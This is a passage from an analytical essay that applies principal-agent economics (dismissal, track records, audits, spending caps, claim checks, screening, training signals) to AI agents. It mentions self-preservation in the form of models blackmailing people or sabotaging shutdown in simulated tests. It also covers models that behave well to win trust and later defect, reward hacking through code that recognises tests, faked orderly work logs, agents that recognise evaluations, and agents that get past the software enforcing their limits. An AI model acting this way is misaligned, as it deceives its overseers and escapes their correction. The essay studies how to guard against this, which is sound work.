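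A user who closes a session in annoyance and opens another with the same model rehires the same agent within seconds. In the formula, *a* is then so large that no wage would deter shirking. Even an AI agent that badly wanted to keep its job would have little reason to fear dismissal by a user who always came back.

Replacing an AI model changes the weights, so it may reduce errors a lot even if the threat of replacement does nothing. Shapiro and Stiglitz assume that all workers are identical, so in their model firing a worker never improves the workforce and only helps to deter the others from shirking. AI models can differ in quality. Suppose half of the available models get 5% of jobs wrong and the other half get 15% wrong, and a company can tell which kind it has only after a trial. Replacing a model that gets 15% wrong with an untried one would lower the expected error rate to about 10%.

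| What the company does | Average error rate |
|---|---|
| Keeps whichever model it starts with | 10% |
| Replaces a bad model once, then keeps the new one | 7.5% |
| Replaces models until it finds a good one | 5% |

No model in this example increases its effort, but the gain depends on the replacement being a different kind of model. Models from the same company often make the same mistakes, and if the second model were always of the same kind as the first, the average would stay at 10%.

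Selection also works when the model isn't told about it, and not telling it may be the better policy. In the simulated tests in which models blackmailed people or sabotaged a shutdown, the models had information that someone meant to replace them or switch them off. A threat that fails to deter may still give a model whose goals include staying in use a reason to hide its errors. Kolt raises a related objection to giving agents values that would make threats effective. An agent that valued its own freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off, which would weaken one of the main ways of stopping harmful behaviour. He adds that switching off an agent can be costly if a business depends on it.

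### Track records

A worker with no bonus and no fear of dismissal may still work hard to impress future employers. In Holmström's model of career concerns, a worker's output is the sum of his ability, his effort and luck. At first nobody knows his ability, including him, and each year employers pay him what they expect him to produce.

If a worker's career lasts three years, and ability and luck vary equally, employers attribute half of any unexpected output in the first year to his ability. After two years, they give each year's output a weight of one-third when estimating his ability. An extra unit of output in the first year therefore raises his later pay by 1/2 + 1/3, or 0.83, while an extra unit in the second year raises it by 0.33 and one in the third year by nothing. If effort *x* costs him *x*²/2, he chooses an effort of 0.83, then 0.33, then zero. An employer who could see his effort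 would want him to choose 1 every year.

Employers expect a manager's early effort and subtract it when they estimate his ability, so he does not fool them. He has to make the effort anyway, because they would otherwise underestimate his ability. Career motives can also do harm, for example when a manager prefers projects that display his talent over projects that make money for the firm.

An AI agent that expects no career won't work harder to build one, but its record is still informative, perhaps more so than a young worker's, because it includes no extra effort made to impress. Suppose a model is equally likely to be a good one that gets 2% of jobs wrong or a bad one that gets 10% wrong. The chance that it is bad falls from 50% to about 15% after 20 jobs have been checked and found correct, and to about 1.4% after 50. Copies of a model share their weights, so customers who use it in the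 same way can pool their records. But the record may stop applying when the developer changes the model or its settings, as Anthropic did with Claude Code's default effort level.

One kind of AI agent does have career concerns. Rauba and colleagues describe models that behave well for now to win trust that they can use later, and their records cannot show this until they misbehave. Suppose a model is equally likely to be good or bad. A good model makes an error in 2% of jobs, and a bad one makes none until someone gives it access to payments. After 50 jobs without an error, the chance that the model is bad rises from 50% to 73%, because a bad model is more likely to produce that record. Trust should therefore come in stages, with a new period of checking whenever an agent receives new powers.

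Rauba and colleagues propose adapting reputation systems and something like credit scores to groups of AI agents. A supervisor can use such scores to decide which agents to rely on for which tasks, even if no agent minds a low score. Kolt doubts that reputation can discipline AI agents, since they may not be sensitive to it, but he cites Assaf Jacob and Roy Shapira's argument that the companies producing them may be very sensitive to it. These companies might even train their agents to take reputation into account.

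### Audits that deter and audits that detect

Random audits show most clearly what a penalty adds. Suppose a worker gains 10 by skipping a check, and loses 200 if an audit catches him. He stops skipping checks if the employer audits a share *p* of tasks such that

200*p* ≥ 10, that is, if *p* ≥ 5%.

The arithmetic is the same as for the threat of dismissal. The employer gets all 1,000 tasks done properly by examining 50 of them. If the penalty were 1,000, she would need to examine only 10.

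Without a penalty, the audit catches only the errors in the tasks it checks. If an AI agent makes 40 errors in 1,000 tasks, auditing 5% of the tasks finds about 2 errors, and auditing 10% finds about 4. To find all 40, the employer would have to check every task, which is the work she hoped to avoid.

The employer can still learn a lot from a small audit. It has about an 88% chance of finding at least one of the 40 errors. If it finds two errors in 50 tasks, her best estimate of the error rate is 4%, although the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5% and 14%. She can also look for the cause of an error. This matters more with AI agents than with people, because a mistake by one copy of a model may well come from a fault that all the copies share, while a careless worker's mistake is little evidence about his colleagues. Suppose 30 of the 40 errors have the same cause, such as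 a database routine that discards any command beginning with a comment. The audit has about a 79% chance of finding one of the 30, and if the employer then fixes the routine, the next 1,000 tasks will contain about 10 errors instead of 40.

Rauba and colleagues suggest auditing tasks when the agent's outputs or behaviour are unusual. Suppose a program flags 100 of the 1,000 tasks as odd, and these include 24 of the 40 errors. Fifty audits of flagged tasks would find 12 errors on average, compared with 2 for fifty random audits. The employer should still do some random audits, because the flagged tasks do not show how common errors are elsewhere, and an agent that hides its misconduct will try to look ordinary.

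Kolt has several doubts about monitoring. Complete monitoring is rarely possible even with people, because principals often hire agents for skills they lack themselves. AI agents can work at a speed and scale that makes watching them expensive, and some of their decisions, such as those made in running an online shop, are hard to judge. He quotes legal scholars who see something circular in asking people to monitor systems meant to outperform people. AI monitors could keep up, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they watch, and people may come to rely on them too much. Kolt adds that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them.

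That last point is strongest for audits that come after the damage. If the software holds a payment until a check has passed, detecting the error prevents it. When the check comes later, the employer can still repair the agent without penalising it. Kolt himself notes that developers have some advantages, since they can read an agent's records and reasoning and run experiments on it that would be impossible with people.

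Kolt's doubts about enforcement are harder to answer. Fines and prison do not obviously deter an agent that by default values neither money nor freedom. A developer cannot simply write the penalty into a language model's objective, as it could with a delivery robot, so it would have to train the model to care about the penalty and then test whether the training had worked. Until someone can do this reliably, the penalty of 200 should fall on the company, which can lose that amount.

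### Limits on what the agent may do

Some principal-agent tools do not depend on pay. In *Optimal delegation*, Alonso and Matouschek (2008) study a principal who cannot make payments depend on what the agent does. She can only commit to a set of permitted decisions, from which a better-informed agent with different preferences picks the one he likes best. In *Benefiting from Bias*, Ball and Gao (2023) trace the problem to Holmström's 1977 work, which showed that under simple assumptions the best set of permitted decisions is an interval.

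Suppose an AI agent buys computing time for a company's projects. Each project's need is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000. Only the agent knows the need, and it always wants to spend 100 more than that. The company's loss is the square of the difference between spending and need. The company can cap spending at *c*.

The cap has an effect only when the agent wants to spend more than *c*, which happens when the need is above *c* − 100. On those projects the agent spends exactly *c*, so the best cap is the average need among them. Needs above *c* − 100 are spread evenly up to 1,000, so

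*c* = ((*c* − 100) + 1,000) ÷ 2, which gives *c* = 900.

The cap affects only the 20% of projects that need more than 800. The agent overspends on some of these and underspends on others, and it still overspends by 100 on the other 80%. The typical miss in the table is the square root of the average squared difference between spending and need.

| Agent overspends by | Best cap | Typical miss with the cap | Typical miss with no cap | Typical miss if every project gets 500 |
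|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 900 | 93 | 100 | 289 |
| 300 | 700 | 232 | 300 | 289 |
| 500 | 500 | 289 | 500 | 289 |

When the agent's bias is small, the cap helps only a little, and the company gains far more from letting the agent use what it knows. At a bias of 500, the company gains nothing from that knowledge and does just as well by giving every project the same amount. Alonso and Matouschek also find that an interval is best when the two sides' preferences are sufficiently aligned. Ball and Gao cite a case in which the bias changes so much with circumstances that the principal does better by offering only two options than by offering an interval.

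If the company knows that the AI agent overspends by exactly 100, and the agent does so from a fixed habit, taking 100 off every request would remove the loss. A strategic agent would respond by asking for 100 more, so the theory does not allow for this correction. To find out which kind of agent it has, the company could make the deduction for a month and see whether requests go up.

A cap also limits errors that have nothing to do with bias. If the agent misreads a project's need as 9,000, it can still spend only 900. The company does not need to know why the agent went wrong, or to find a reward that the agent responds to.

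In Ball and Gao's model, the agent does not know at first what is needed and has to make an effort to find out. The best set of permitted decisions can then have a gap in the middle as well as a cap, but whether the gap helps depends on the agent's motives. Suppose an AI agent handles refunds of up to 100 and tends to give 50 when it has not looked into the complaint. A rule against refunds between 40 and 60 forces an uninformed agent to choose a refund that is probably too high or too low. An agent that dislikes both bad refunds and investigation then has more reason to investigate. If the agent does not weigh these against each other, the rule just makes its uninformed refunds worse.

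Removing options worked in Thaman's benchmark, where closing the loopholes ended most of the gaming. But limits fail when agents get past the software that enforces them, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. Someone also has to think of each limit in advance. In Kolt's example, a user who wants to make $1 million on a retail platform could set a maximum for each transaction, but only if they foresaw the need for one.

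### Checking claims without fines

Audits deter much less when nobody can fine the agent, but the principal can sometimes refuse a request instead. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman worked out the best rule for such cases in 2014. In their model, a principal has one item to give away, several agents want it, and she can pay to check whether a claim is true.

Suppose two AI agents work for different teams, and each requests the same block of computing time. The time is worth between 0 and 100 to the company for each team, with every value equally likely, and only that team's agent knows the value. Checking a claim costs the company 8. If the company ignores the claims and always gives the time to team A, it gets 50 on average. If it always checks the higher claim and grants it when true, it gets an average of 66.7 − 8 = 58.7.

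The best rule combines the two. Team A gets the time without a check unless B claims at least 40, in which case the company checks the higher claim and grants it if it is true. The threshold comes from comparing the two options. If B's value is *v*, the higher of the two values is 50 + *v*²/200 on average, so paying 8 for a check is worthwhile when

*v*²/200 ≥ 8, that is, when *v* ≥ 40.

This rule gives the company 60.8 on average. Neither agent can gain by exaggerating. If B's true value is 30 and it claims 90, the company checks the claim and refuses it. A gets the time anyway when B's claim is low, and otherwise faces the same check.

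The agents need a goal, but their prompts can supply one without any payment. An agent that exaggerates out of trained habit may go on doing so after every refusal. The check still stops the false claim, but the company pays 8 each time, so after a few such claims it should ignore that agent's claims. An agent that honestly overestimates its team's need will cause the same problem. In that case, the company is using the check to catch a mistake, and the threshold of 40 may no longer be right.

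### Choosing among candidates

Employers can also screen candidates by offering a choice of contracts, as when a contract that paid only for success attracted the better of two candidates. This doesn't work on AI models, which do not choose between contracts, but the principal can test a model far more than she could test a person. A model that fails on at least 1% of tasks has less than a 5% chance of passing 300 independent trials. Few applicants would do 300 trial tasks, but a company can run a model through them overnight. It can then deploy the same weights it tested, whereas a person's performance in an interview may not last.

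Rauba and colleagues ask for screening that distinguishes superficial from robust alignment, which is harder to do. Three hundred trials without an error are weak evidence if the model can recognise a trial or has learned only to make its work look finished. A smaller number of trials on real tasks, graded by what happens afterwards, is therefore better than a larger number of artificial ones.

Rauba and colleagues also list tournaments, in which an employer gives a prize to whoever does best. The prize gives people a reason to try. With AI agents, a user can run five on the same task and keep the best result without giving a prize. This selects well if the user can recognise good work, but badly if she relies on a score that the agents can game. Suppose agents game the score in 10% of runs, and doing so always produces the top score. The chance that the winner of five runs gamed the score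 is then 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, roughly four times the rate for a single run.

Another of their proposals is an internal prediction market, in which people bet on questions such as whether a project will finish on time. The prices are informative because people lose money on wrong bets and so have a reason to be careful. An AI agent betting with credits it does not value has no such reason. The principal can get much of the same information by asking several agents for probabilities, recording how accurate each one is and giving more weight to the accurate ones. Employees who know the agents could still bet real money on the agents' work.

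### Signals in training

Holmström's informativeness principle can also help a developer decide what to reward in training. Under this principle, a signal is worth adding only if it provides information about the agent's action that the outcome does not.

Suppose a coding agent can either repair a program honestly or write code that recognises the tests and passes them. Both methods always pass the visible tests, so rewarding a pass does not favour the honest one. If the agent also earns a reward of 1 for passing hidden tests, which honest repairs pass 90% of the time and the trick passes 20% of the time, the honest method earns 0.7 more on average. Rewarding tidy formatting would not help separate the two methods if both produce equally tidy code.

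Training can also destroy the signal. Take the work log from the repair examples, which looks orderly 90% of the time after real effort and 30% of the time after none, and suppose the agent skips the work in half of its sessions. The chance that it skipped the work is then 25% if the log is orderly and 87.5% if it is disorderly. But if the developer rewards orderly logs, the model may learn to write them whether or not it did the work. The chance of skipping would then be 50% after an orderly log, the same as before the user read it.

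The developer therefore has to choose, for each signal, whether to use it to shape the model or to inspect it. An employer has a milder version of this problem, since workers who know what she measures will attend to it. Keeping some signals out of training, such as the contents of the written reasoning, preserves them for audits, but the model then can't learn from them. Rauba and colleagues argue that better reward signals cannot be the whole solution, because such signals have not stopped self-preservation goals from emerging. They want developers to use mechanism design as well.

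Holmstrom and Milgrom's work on jobs with several tasks suggests separating the tasks according to how well the employer can measure them. One worker can then have strong incentives for the measurable tasks without neglecting the others, which go to someone else on a fixed wage. A user can copy part of this by having one session make the program pass its tests and another look only for cases the tests do not cover. The second session has its own token budget, so work on passing the tests cannot crowd out its search, and the user can see which half of the job went wrong.

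In training, the separation is much less secure. A developer could give strong rewards only on tasks where the score captures nearly everything that matters, such as mathematical proofs that a program can verify, and weak rewards elsewhere. But the same weights do both kinds of work, so gaming learned in one can spread to the other, as it did in *Countdown-Code*, whereas giving a salesman a commission does not change how the accountant behaves.

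### The tools and the causes of error

In the table, "works" means a tool does what its theory intends, "works differently" means it only informs or selects, and "shifts to the company" means it acts on the company behind the AI agent. The last column covers vendors and overseers who save money or effort unobserved. The table leaves out any AI agent that finds effort a burden and wants its reward, because it would respond to these tools much as a person does.

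| Tool | Incompetence or noise | Gaming learned in training | Hidden disposition | Self-interest of companies and overseers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance pay and warranties | Shifts to the company | Shifts to the company | Shifts to the company | Works |
| Threat of dismissal | Works differently, by replacing the model | Works differently, by replacing the model | Works differently, once the disposition shows | Works if customers can leave |
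| Career concerns | Works differently, as a track record | Works differently, if someone checks the work itself | Lapses while the model behaves well to win trust | Works |
| Random audits | Works differently, by finding shared causes | Works differently, by finding shared causes | Works if the model wants to avoid being caught | Works if there is a penalty |
| Limits on discretion | Works | Works where the limit closes the shortcut | Works if the software enforces it | Lapses where the customer cannot see the company's choice |
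| Checking claims without fines | Works differently, by catching mistakes | Works differently, by catching exaggeration | Works if the model wants what it asks for | Works |
| Testing before hiring | Works | Works if the test resists gaming | Lapses if the model recognises the test | Lapses if the vendor changes models afterwards |
| Tournaments | Works differently, as a choice of the best run | Lapses if the score can be gamed | Lapses | Works |
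| Separating measurable work | Works differently, by showing which part failed | Works differently, between sessions more than in training | Lapses | Works |
| More informative signals | Works differently, through training | Works differently, through training | Works differently, if training leaves the signal alone | Works |
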